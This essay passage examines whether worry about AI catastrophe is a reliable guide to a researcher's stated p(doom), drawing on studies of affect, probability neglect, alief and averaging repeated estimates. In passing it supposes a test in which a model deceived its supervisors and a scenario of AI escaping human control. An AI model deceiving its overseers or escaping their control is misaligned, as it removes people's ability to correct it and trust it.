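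Vazard follows recent theories that treat anxiety as a response to a threat that is possible but uncertain. On this view, people can't be anxious about whether something will happen once they know the answer. Students who know they have failed an exam may be miserable, but they are no longer anxious about whether they failed. A researcher's anxiety about AI would then be compatible with nearly any p(doom), as the feeling of uncertainty is on Spatan's account, though it might fade and give way to something more like grief as their credence approached 1.

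### The affect heuristic and the two dread factors

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues proposed that people often judge how dangerous something is by how they feel about it, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. Someone who wonders how risky nuclear power is may answer with how they feel about it instead. If so, good news about its benefits should make it seem safer, even if the news has no bearing on safety.

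Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues found this pattern in 2000. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022) with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading a short text about each. People who read that the benefits were high lowered their ratings of the risks, and people who read that the risks were high lowered their ratings of the benefits. Reading that the benefits were low did not change the risk ratings. Efendic and colleagues warn that these results do not show that feeling is the cause. Readers may assume, for example, that a well-designed technology is both useful and safe.

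If the heuristic affects opinions about AI, a researcher whose model has just helped to find a new drug may feel that AI is less dangerous. But usefulness is no evidence of safety here, and it could increase the danger, because people will hand more control to systems that work well.

Slovic's group also studied which features of a hazard make people see it as risky, and found two main factors. The dread factor combines a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe and the feeling of dread itself. The unknown factor covers hazards that are new, poorly understood, hard to observe or slow to do harm. An AI catastrophe would presumably score high on both, and we can tell this without any idea of how probable it is.

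Loewenstein and colleagues propose what they call the risk-as-feelings hypothesis. They argue that people both assess a risk and have feelings about it, and that these two responses have partly different causes. The assessment depends mostly on how bad and how likely the outcome is. The feelings also depend on how vividly the person can picture the outcome, how soon it might come and what has happened to them before. The two responses can therefore conflict, as in people who are terrified of flying but know that driving is more dangerous. When they conflict, people often act on their feelings.

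Feelings respond to probability too, but apparently not much. In several experiments, people waited through a countdown for an electric shock. Their heart rate and sweating increased with the strength of the shock they expected, but the probability of the shock made no difference unless it was zero. In another study, people said what they would pay for risky investments and how much they would worry while waiting for the result. Probability had a statistically significant effect on the prices but not on the worry. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one can be due to chance.

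### Electric shocks, kisses and money

The best-known experiments on emotion and probability are those of Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to get out of it. Other people imagined a chance of losing $20. The median answers were:

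| Outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of losing money as to avoid a 1% chance, but only about 1.4 times as much when the threat was a shock. Each person saw only one probability, though. Someone who had considered both would surely have offered more to avoid the 99% chance of a shock.

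Rottenstreich and Hsee also offered 40 people an imaginary choice between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss. When there was only a 1% chance of either prize, 70% did, as expected if an exciting prize loses less of its appeal than money does as it becomes less likely. But when a large international project put the same choice to 7,218 people, 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records this as a failed replication and lists no other attempt to repeat the paper's experiments.

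The failure casts doubt on the kiss result but doesn't directly test the shock result, which has some support from similar experiments. In one, people said they would want the same payment for accepting a painful shock whether its chance was 1% or 100%.

Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, improved on the original design by comparing each person's choices about side effects with the same person's choices about money. Forty students in Basel first said what they would pay to avoid various side effects of a drug. Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. The student then chose between a drug with a 15% chance of causing fever and one with a 10% chance of insomnia, and separately between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25. The second option has the smaller expected loss in both cases, 2.50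 francs against 3. Students chose the option with the smaller expected loss 61% of the time for money, but only 49% of the time for side effects.

Some of this could be carelessness, since people often choose differently when they face the same gamble twice. But in a later experiment, Pachur and colleagues recorded what information people looked at and found that they looked less at the probabilities when choosing between drugs. This seems better evidence than the shock payments, though a side effect such as fever is very different from human extinction.

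### Neglecting a probability and overestimating it

Sunstein (2002) gave the name "probability neglect" to the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome is and pay too little attention to its probability. Suppose two people refuse to fly after a plane crash. The first thinks the next plane may well crash too, and so overestimates the probability, perhaps because a recent crash comes easily to mind. The second accepts that the danger is tiny but keeps picturing the fall, and so neglects a probability they have estimated correctly. Sunstein admits that in practice it is often hard to tell which has happened.

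If a frightening scenario leads a researcher to raise their p(doom) from 1% to 10% without new evidence, their credence has changed for a bad reason. If it instead leads them to neglect probability, their credence may still be 1%, although they feel as worried as someone at 10% might. If they then take the dread as a sign of their credence and report 10%, their neglect of probability will have led them to overestimate the risk.

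Sunstein tested the idea on 83 law students, who said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read only that the risk was cancer, while others read a gruesome description of the disease. The average answers were:

| Description | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $71 | $194 | 173% |
| Gruesome | $133 | $241 | 81% |

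As Sunstein had predicted, the tenfold rise in risk produced a smaller percentage increase among students who had read the gruesome description. But the difference wasn't statistically significant, and in dollars the two increases were almost the same, $123 and $108. The gruesome wording seems more likely to have added about $50 to every answer than to have made students ignore the probability.

Experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues suggest a much larger effect. They compared radon, a gas that seeps naturally out of the ground, with radiation from nuclear waste. At the same level of risk, people felt far more threatened by the waste. Outrage at the waste affected people's reactions nearly as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. When the experimenters helped people compare the risk with more familiar ones, the effect shrank, but only to the equivalent of a 2,000-fold difference.

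### Why extinction may feel too small

Worry is also a poor measure of how many people would die. In *Music, pandas, and muggers*, Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) distinguish valuing something by calculation, where each additional unit counts for about the same, from valuing it by feeling, where the amount makes little difference. In one of their experiments, people who saw pandas represented as dots offered more to save four than to save one, while people who saw pictures offered about the same for either number. Similarly, Kogut and Ritov (2005) found that people would give more to treat one sick child, whose name and picture they had seen, than to treat a group of eight who needed the same total sum.

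Nobody has measured how this continues up to eight billion deaths, but suppose, for illustration, that how bad a disaster feels equals the base-10 logarithm of the number of deaths. A thousand deaths would then feel 3 units bad, and eight billion 9.9. If worry is this felt badness times the probability, a 10% chance of a thousand deaths gives a worry of 0.3, while a 1% chance of extinction gives only 0.1. The researcher would worry three times as much about the smaller disaster, although its expected death toll is 100, compared with 80 million for the extinction risk.

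Worry can therefore be out of proportion to a risk in both directions at once. The researcher may be more worried than a 1% risk would normally make them, because the catastrophe is new and vivid, and still be less worried than a 1% risk of killing everyone warrants. If someone concludes that their p(doom) must be below 10% because they would otherwise be far more frightened, they are assuming that their fear rises in proportion to the stakes.

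### From worry to a probability

Even if worry did keep pace with both probability and stakes, it wouldn't reveal the probability by itself. Suppose worry equals the probability of an outcome times its stakes. A 1% chance of something with stakes of 100 produces a worry of 1, and so does a 10% chance of something with stakes of 10. To recover the probability, the researcher has to divide the worry by how high the stakes feel to them. If they put that at 100 when it is really 10, their answer will be ten times too low.

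The electric shocks in Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiment also suggest that a small mistake about how worried one is can produce a large mistake in the probability inferred from it. Suppose that worry grows with some power of the probability. The power that fits the payments for the shock is ln(10/7)/ln(99), or about 0.08. To get back from worry to probability, one has to raise the worry to the inverse power, about 13. The last column shows how far off the inferred probability would be if the researcher thought they were 10% more worried than they were.

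| If worry grows | Effect of a 99-fold rise in probability | Inferred probability is too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to probability | 99 times the worry | 1.1 |
| Like the payments to avoid losing $20 | 18 times | 1.2 |
| Like the payments to avoid a shock | 1.4 times | 3.4 |

Two payments can't establish a formula, and a payment isn't a measure of worry. But if dread of AI behaves anything like dread of a shock, then to infer a probability from worry, a researcher would have to know how worried they were more precisely than anyone does in ordinary life. Mood alone could easily change how worried they felt by 10%.

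### Comparing catastrophes with equal stakes

The researcher could try to hold the stakes constant by comparing AI only with other things that might kill everyone. Suppose they put the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic at 1% and are three times as worried about extinction from AI. If worry is probability times stakes, and the stakes are the same, their credence in extinction from AI must be 3%. Ramsey would have pointed out that the 1% has to come from somewhere other than worry, but the comparison would still be useful.

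YouGov (2025) held the stakes constant in this way when it asked 1,128 Americans in August 2025 which things were most likely to cause human extinction. Respondents could choose up to three; 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. But they were judging likelihood directly, and they might have ranked the causes differently if YouGov had asked which worried them most.

The order could differ because worry also depends on features unrelated to probability or stakes. If these features make AI three times as worrying as an equally likely pandemic, they fully explain why the researcher worries more about AI, and the two credences are equal.

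Blame is probably one of the most important influences on worry. Radon and nuclear waste carried the same risk in Sandman's experiments, but somebody had produced the waste. An asteroid is like radon, and AI is like the waste, since particular companies are building it and making money from it. An engineered pandemic is a fairer comparison for AI than an asteroid is, because people would be to blame for the pandemic too.

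AI researchers can change an experiment or object to a product launch, while the public can do very little. This greater control may lead researchers to feel less dread than outsiders with the same credence. Lack of familiarity, however, should increase dread, because AI is newer than nuclear weapons, which people have had eighty years to get used to.

Working with a technology every day could dull worry about it or keep renewing it. In a YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race. The figure was 43% among people who had worked in the technology industry, so exposure seems to make little difference overall, though many of those people will never have worked on AI and the most worried may have left.

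A researcher might do better to compare their worry about AI today with their worry last year, since the stakes and most other features of the risk haven't changed. If they are now twice as worried, they can ask what caused the increase. It could be evidence, such as a test in which a model deceived its supervisors, but it could also be a film, a new baby or a bad month.

### Surveys of worry and judged probability

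If worry were a good sign of credence, people who think an AI catastrophe is likely would be much more worried about it than other people. Few surveys have asked the same people about both worry and probability, and the closest ones mostly ask about priorities instead of worry.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of the others. The figures are rounded, but the two groups evidently differed very little.

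Voters may still have been worried. Someone may be badly frightened of AI and still rank the cost of living higher because they think a politician can do something about prices. Or many people who tell a pollster that extinction is "likely" may have no settled credence that high. In either case, no one could have worked out what a voter would say about the probability from their priorities.

General questions about mood are even less help. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans in spring how they felt about advances in AI, 54% said cautious, 47% concerned and 38% sceptical, and people could choose several answers. Someone may be concerned about losing a job, which has no connection with p(doom). People's opinions about AI also don't all become more pessimistic together. YouGov had earlier found that concern about AI ending the human race had risen since March 2025, while fewer people expected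 AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry.

An older poll gives a more direct reason not to treat levels of concern as probabilities. YouGov found that 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, a lower figure than for several particular causes, including AI. Extinction from AI can't be more probable than extinction overall. YouGov suggests that mentioning a cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned, although it asked respondents about a cause only if they thought it plausible.

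AI researchers may show a similar gap between concern and judged probability. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Yet the AI Impacts respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. The surveys asked different people different questions, which alone may explain the contrast. But someone could easily assign 5% to a danger they had hardly considered without worrying about it, then start to worry after learning more without changing their estimate.

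*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a better design. The Harvard audience reported their perceived risk, their confidence and the priority they would give to reducing the risk, before and after the discussion. By adding a question about worry, researchers could test whether people who became more worried also raised their estimates.

### What emotion may detect

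The philosopher Sabine Roeser thinks it is a mistake to judge worry by how well it measures probability. She argues that emotions such as fear, sympathy and indignation help people notice morally important features of a risk, including whether the people exposed to it consented, whether it is fairly distributed and who profits. An estimate of expected deaths leaves these out. She accepts that emotions, like calculations, can be mistaken, and thinks people should examine their emotions critically without setting them aside.

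Slovic and others hold the related view that ordinary people have a "rival rationality" that experts should learn from. Sunstein concedes that people reasonably care about more than the number of deaths. But he thinks they usually disagree with experts because they know less or neglect probability, and only sometimes because they have different values.

The two positions are easier to reconcile for AI than they look. If a few companies impose a 1% risk of extinction on everybody else without asking, it is reasonable to be angrier about this than about a 1% risk from an asteroid, and to do more to stop it. On Roeser's view the extra worry isn't an error, but it comes from the lack of consent, which doesn't make the catastrophe any more likely. So if Roeser is right, worry is an even less reliable sign of probability than it would be if it depended only on probability and stakes, and a researcher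 who reports 10% because the risk is outrageous has mistakenly included a moral judgement in a probability estimate.

Emotion can also carry information about probability when people have had the chance to learn. In an experiment by Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues, people drew cards from four decks. Two decks paid more per card but had occasional losses large enough that anyone who kept drawing from them would lose money. After some practice, most people began to sweat slightly before they reached for a bad deck. Patients with damage to the front of the brain didn't, and they often went bankrupt even though they understood the game and wanted to win.

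Loewenstein and colleagues point out that one could easily redesign the game so that the risky decks paid best in the long run, and fear would then make people poorer. In either version, the players' unease comes from cards they have already turned over. Researchers have experience with models, so their unease about a particular model may likewise be well worth heeding, but they have no such experience with extinction.

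Calm deserves as much suspicion as dread. Sunstein cites a study in which 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seatbelt if the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. A risk that small doesn't feel like anything, but over 50,000 trips it adds up to more than 1%. People also stay calm about floods, which are hard to picture, and leave their houses uninsured even when the government pays much of the premium. A researcher who feels no dread of AI may have good reasons for thinking it safe, or may find it hard to imagine how a catastrophe would begin.

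Fear can even produce calm, by making people avoid the subject. In the 1960s Howard Leventhal and Jean Watts showed visitors to a state fair films about smoking and lung cancer. Those who saw the most frightening film were the least willing to have a chest X-ray afterwards, although they cut down on smoking. While Gowers was avoiding the question of AI risk out of a similar fear, he could have felt fairly calm at almost any level of risk.

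## Checking a stated p(doom) against a gut reaction

Gowers may have felt calm about AI because he was avoiding the question, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked on it and still felt calm. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he recalls laughing when he first heard of the danger in 2013. He later found the argument strong enough to take seriously, but the danger never felt real to him. When he asked someone how to imagine AI killing everybody, the answer was "whirling knives". By contrast, he could picture a nuclear war, with its charred cities and poisoned ash.

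At the time, he took his calm as a sign that the argument might be wrong. He still thinks that people who say they believe something, but don't feel or act like it, should wonder why. But he now trusts this gut reaction less, because it kept changing when he had learned almost nothing. For example, he had expected language models to improve fast, but was still shaken when he first used the new ones.

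Carlsmith's explicit estimate had problems too. In a 2021 report he gave a 5% probability of catastrophe by 2070, and a 65% probability that people would build the kind of advanced AI that could cause one. These imply a risk of 5/65, or about 8%, if such AI is built. He then imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, and realised that he would be "more than 8% scared". He soon more than doubled his estimate.

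### Present credence and expected future credence

Carlsmith relies on the rule that a person's credence now should equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely they are to end up with each.

People can still predict which way their credence will move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make them surer. The likely rise is only one percentage point, and a 1% chance of falling to zero balances it.

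Suppose a researcher has a p(doom) of 10%. They think it 60% likely that within a year AI systems will be running whole laboratories without supervision. They expect that seeing this would alarm them and bring them to 20%, and that otherwise they would drop to 5%. Their expected future credence is

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%

So they should either raise their p(doom) to 14% without waiting for the laboratories or find a mistake in one of the other numbers.

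The mistake might be in the reaction the researcher expects to have. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying, who knows that a crash will seem far more likely once they are on the plane but shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. If the researcher thinks panic would account for a quarter of the 20%, so that what they saw would justify only 15%, the average falls to 11%. They can't use the rule to work out how much of the reaction would be panic. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self, who will have more data, and he says he would take it equally seriously if that future self turned out to be less afraid.

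The rule also limits how likely a large rise in credence can be. Nobody should give more than a 1/x chance to their credence becoming x times as high, because that possibility alone would make the average of their possible future credences higher than their present one. Someone at 1% should therefore be at least 90% sure that they will never reach 10%. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, which allows at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. The same limit applies to the chance of survival, so Yampolskiy's 99.99% p(doom) allows at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

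Within these limits, a person who thinks catastrophe unlikely can still expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace in which you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, you think it 10% likely to be big enough to kill you, so your credence in dying is 8%. If the river has no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile downstream. You should expect to see no sign, which will raise your credence in dying to 10%. Someone who thinks that powerful AI will probably arrive and will probably be safe is in much the same position, though they can't expect their credence in catastrophe to rise from 8% to 50%.

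### Whether events since 2023 bear him out

Carlsmith worried that people would grow more afraid with each new model, even when it was no better than they had predicted. Some people have become more afraid. In Robins (2026), *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, for example, a blogger reports a rise from 3.38% to 17.42% in just over a year. By the 1/x rule, someone at 3.38% should have seen at most a 19% chance of ever reaching 17.42%.

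The change can also be downwards. *My AI vibes are shifting* reports a "vibewise" drop from about 5% to about 1%. A rise needn't be a mistake, either. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that September, when millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely calculate the risk of extinction. Researchers had been publishing such estimates for years, but they were new information to people who had never heard of them.

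Checking whether someone has made the mistake Carlsmith describes requires both their earlier p(doom) and their earlier forecast of AI progress. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave both, and their figures are consistent. They thought human-level AI had a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. If learning that it would arrive by then would raise their p(doom) from 0.38% to 1.6%, learning that it wouldn't would only have to lower it to about 0.2% for the weighted average to equal 0.38%. Because they thought early human-level AI was unlikely, they could raise their estimates substantially now without having ignored anything they knew in 2022.

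The same goes for anyone surprised by AI's recent results in mathematics. It is harder to excuse a researcher who predicted 2025's benchmark scores almost exactly and then doubled their p(doom) on seeing them. Such researchers probably exist, but nobody seems to have counted them. Carlsmith also warns against keeping an estimate low just to look consistent. If the old figure was too low, as he thinks his 5% was, the best response is to say "oops" and change it.

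### Saying 20% and saving for retirement

Suppose a researcher says their p(doom) is 20% but feels calm and pays into a pension. If the catastrophe has a 20% chance of coming before they retire in 30 years, their savings lose a fifth of their expected value. That is equivalent to earning about 4.2% a year instead of 5%, and few people would stop saving for that reason. At a p(doom) of 90%, the equivalent return would be a loss of about 2.8% a year. Paying into a pension is therefore some evidence against a credence of 90%, but hardly any against 20%.

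The calm is harder to interpret. It may show that 20% isn't the researcher's real degree of belief, perhaps because they picked the number up from colleagues and never really accepted it. It may also be what the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls an alief, an automatic response that can conflict with what a person believes.

Gendler's *Alief and Belief* (2007) describes visitors to a glass walkway extending 70 feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon. They believe it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it. But the sight of the drop frightens them and makes them want to retreat, much as it did Hume's man in the iron cage. This reaction is an alief, which combines a feeling, a readiness to act and a way of representing a situation. The three are linked by association, and something in a person's surroundings or thoughts triggers them together. Gendler's *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (2008)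 describes an alief more simply, as roughly an innate or habitual tendency to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way.

Aliefs can persist regardless of what a person knows. In an experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues that Gendler retells, people watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then chose which to label as sugar and which to label "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were reluctant to drink from a cup sweetened from the second bottle because the word "cyanide" put them off, even though they didn't think the bottle contained any. It would be a mistake to infer that they had a low but real credence in being poisoned.

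A researcher's calm could also be an alief, an automatic response to an ordinary office and a familiar routine. Carlsmith points out that many people have no gut sense that they will die, and that this is not much evidence that they won't. Someone who is certain they will die but rarely dreads it shouldn't conclude from a lack of dread about AI that their credence in catastrophe is below 20%.

High stakes can help distinguish an alief from a belief. H. H. Price described a man who avoids walking under ladders but goes straight under one when he is late for a train. Price called this a half-belief, which the man drops when it becomes inconvenient. Gendler says that if her child were in danger on the other side of a glass bridge, she would hesitate but still cross. She acts on her belief, and the alief only makes this harder. If the researcher relies on the 20% when choosing a job or advising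 a government, but feels calm throughout, the calm is probably an alief. It is more likely that they never believed the 20% if they ignore it whenever acting on it would require a sacrifice.

Not everyone thinks aliefs exist. Kwong (2012) argues in *Resisting Aliefs* that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, would say that the researcher, like Juliet, is in between believing and not believing. Crane and Farkas (2022) mention another explanation in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, that a person's beliefs are fragmented. On this view, a researcher might have one credence at work and another at the bank.

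Carlsmith's own experience fits this last possibility fairly well. On some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for doom seems oddly specific to him. Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, so different considerations produce different numbers. If a gut reaction is a second credence, it may reflect evidence that the stated 20% leaves out, and so deserve some weight, while an alief about the office deserves none.

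### Surprise, rankings and second guesses

People can check a stated p(doom) by imagining each outcome and asking how surprising it would be. At 10%, news that AI had escaped all human control and was about to kill everyone should be slightly more surprising than a fair coin landing heads three times in a row. At 60%, survival should be mildly surprising. Someone who says 60% but would find survival unremarkable has probably overstated their credence. The check is crude because people can be surprised by things they expected, as Carlsmith was by the language models.

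A researcher can also rank AI against other risks. If they put a nuclear war that kills most people at 5% and an AI catastrophe at 20%, but the war seems more likely to them, at least one of the numbers doesn't fit how likely the events seem. They need to rank the risks by likelihood rather than worry, because worry also depends on the stakes and on who is to blame. Gowers writes that until recently his "anxiety of choice" was climate change, but this doesn't show that he thought it more likely than AI to cause extinction.

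The check with the most research behind it is to make a second estimate later and average the two. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Without warning, they then asked for a second guess, either immediately or three weeks later. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) lists these results alongside two attempts to repeat the immediate version, by Hourihan and Benjamin and by Banker and McCoy. The errors below are mean squared errors.

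| Study | Second guess | Error of first guess | Error of the average | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | At once | 555 | 508 | 8% |
| Vul and Pashler | After three weeks | 542 | 447 | 18% |
| Hourihan and Benjamin | At once | 502 | 484 | 4% |
| Banker and McCoy | At once | 463 | 452 | 2% |

The last reduction could be due to chance. Steegen and colleagues then ran a larger experiment, with an analysis they had fixed in advance, and found that averaging helped both immediately and after three weeks. The second guesses in the original study were worse than the first, so people hadn't looked up the answers. Averaging helped because the two guesses were wrong in partly different ways.

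Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, explain when averaging two of your own guesses helps. If the true value is 100 and the guesses are 110 and 80, the average is 95, which is closer than either guess. If the guesses are 110 and 120, the average is 115, which is worse than the first guess. To get more varied guesses, they told 50 students in Basel to assume that their first estimate of a historical date was wrong, think of reasons why, and guess again. Averaging the two guesses improved accuracy by 4.1 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for students who simply guessed twice. Averaging a student's first guess with another random student's improved it by 7.1 points. About a quarter of those who argued against their first estimate became less accurate.

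Other researchers have varied the second guess in different ways. A study with 6,425 participants, whose abstract is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd* (2020), proposes answering as someone you often disagree with would. In *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom of the inner crowd*, people averaged their own estimate with their guess at public opinion. This also improved accuracy, and it worked better for people who were confident in their first answer.

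These experiments mostly concerned dates and quantities that somebody could look up. In *How the "Wisdom of the Inner Crowd" Can Boost Accuracy*, Litvinova, Herzog and colleagues studied confidence judgements, which are closer to p(doom). They found that averaging a person's two confidence judgements about the same decision improved accuracy. A researcher could write down a p(doom), put it away for three weeks, assume that it was wrong, estimate again and average the two.

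The obvious problem is that the researcher will remember the first figure. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, found a related limit when people estimated how many asterisks they had just seen. After 12 practice trials with feedback, people became much more accurate but gave nearly the same answer each time, so averaging their own answers no longer helped, although averaging them with other people's still did. Someone who has said "10%" in every interview for two years will also give the same answer each time, but without the feedback that made the participants more accurate.

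### Weighting a stated figure and a gut figure

Suppose the researcher's stated p(doom) is 10%, but their gut reaction suggests 1%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, and averaging the log-odds gives 3.2%. Both methods give the two figures equal weight, which they may not deserve.

Treat each figure as an estimate of the log-odds that the evidence really supports, and suppose that neither is systematically too high or too low. Let the typical errors (standard deviations) of the stated and gut figures be s₁ and s₂, and let r be the correlation between the errors. The average with the smallest expected squared error gives the stated figure a weight of

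w = (s₂² − r s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

and the gut figure the remaining 1 − w.

Say that the stated figure has a typical error of 1 and the gut figure 2. An error of 1 is already large, since it turns 10% into about 4% or 23%. If the errors are unrelated, w = 4/5 = 0.8. In log-odds, 10% is −2.20 and 1% is −4.60, so the combined estimate is

0.8 × (−2.20) + 0.2 × (−4.60) = −2.68

which is a probability of about 6.4%. The result changes considerably if the two figures tend to be wrong together:

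| Correlation between errors | Weight on stated 10% | Weight on gut 1% | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 6.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 1.18 | −0.18 | 14.7% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the gut reaction adds nothing. At 0.7 it has a negative weight, so a gut figure of 1% raises the estimate. This is because, if both figures contain the same error and the gut figure contains more of it, a very low gut figure is a sign that the error has pulled both down.

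Nobody has had the feedback needed to measure s₁, s₂ and r for any researcher's opinion about AI, so I wouldn't trust the 6.4% any more than the 10%. The formula still shows that a gut reaction can correct a stated figure only to the extent that their errors differ. Even in the best case in the table, where the errors are unrelated, combining the two reduces the typical error only from 1 to 0.89.

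### When the number came from the gut

A stated p(doom) is often itself a gut reaction, as Hinton conceded when he called such figures gut feelings, although the 10% discussed so far was assumed to come from something else, perhaps a long argument. *My AI vibes are shifting* was written in about half an hour. Robins gives reasons for his figure, but its decimal places don't make it more exact than the judgements behind it.

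Suppose the researcher's 10% was how likely the catastrophe felt on Monday, and on Tuesday it feels like 1%. These are two readings of the same feeling, and neither is a check on the other. Since there is no reason to think one day's feeling is more accurate, s₁ and s₂ are equal, and the formula weights the two figures equally for any correlation below 1, giving a combined estimate of 3.2%. If the correlation is 0.9, averaging reduces the typical error by less than 3%. The same 10% and 1% can therefore combine to 10%, 6.4% or 3.2%, depending on where the numbers came from.

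The more common danger is treating agreement between the stated figure and the gut reaction as confirmation. A researcher who says 10% and finds that 10% feels right may think they have confirmed it, but if the figure came from that feeling, the agreement adds no evidence. The same problem can arise with a calculated figure, which will start to feel right after years of repetition.

Carlsmith's check on his 5% worked better because he worked out what the figure implied about a situation he hadn't considered directly, then asked whether that felt right, rather than whether 5% did. A researcher whose number was a gut reaction can do the same by estimating the chance that powerful AI arrives and the risk if it does, then comparing the product with the original figure. If the figures differ, the researcher has at least learned that their opinion isn't settled yet.

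### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

When someone states a gut feeling as a number, other people may take it for more than a gut feeling. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), Harford mockingly suggests that anyone who finds it too vexing to think through all the complications can always make up a number. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued the point at length in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

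Narayanan and Kapoor think that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts what people do, and that a probability by itself isn't one. Insurers can justify the probability of a car accident from records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, although none has hit within recorded history, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. AI catastrophe has neither a record of similar events nor a reliable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of its probability "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the explanations that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found mostly speculation that anybody might offer.

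Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show a forecaster's skill at judging such small risks, though a good record might otherwise be grounds for trusting a forecaster who gives no reasons. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except that they say 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take around a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart by their Brier scores.

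The trillion figure assumes that true probabilities are spread evenly, so only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. Testing the forecasters only on very rare events would take far fewer forecasts. As the earlier calculation with 299 forecasts showed, a few hundred independent ones can start to make "1%" look too high. But hundreds of independent events that resemble an AI catastrophe are very hard to find, so the paper's conclusion still holds even though the trillion figure is misleading.

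Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and in some circles a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. They leave out reasons why estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict AI. That may be a fair rule for a government, but it isn't a reason to think the risk is small.

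A reader, Aryeh Englander, made a similar point in AI Snake Oil's comments. The essay says that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Englander asked how its authors could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander replied that the policies should also help if it is high. I think this is the best of the replies. A government that ignores every p(doom) still has to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, and in doing so it implicitly treats the risk as large or small.

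Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability can express a degree of belief without past frequencies to base it on. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and deny only that a government should act on p(doom) estimates.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argues in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress well, and that they complement other tools such as scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about forecasts of AI progress. The two sides disagree about whether a good record on progress is evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, and the near-zero correlations in the 2022 tournament give little support to the product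 manager's position.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes asking experts for more than a probability. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might reasonably put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But you know only that at least one of the six sides has a star and at most four do. Lohn calls the 1/6 your Belief and the 4/6 its Plausibility, and the gap between them is due to your ignorance of the other three sides.

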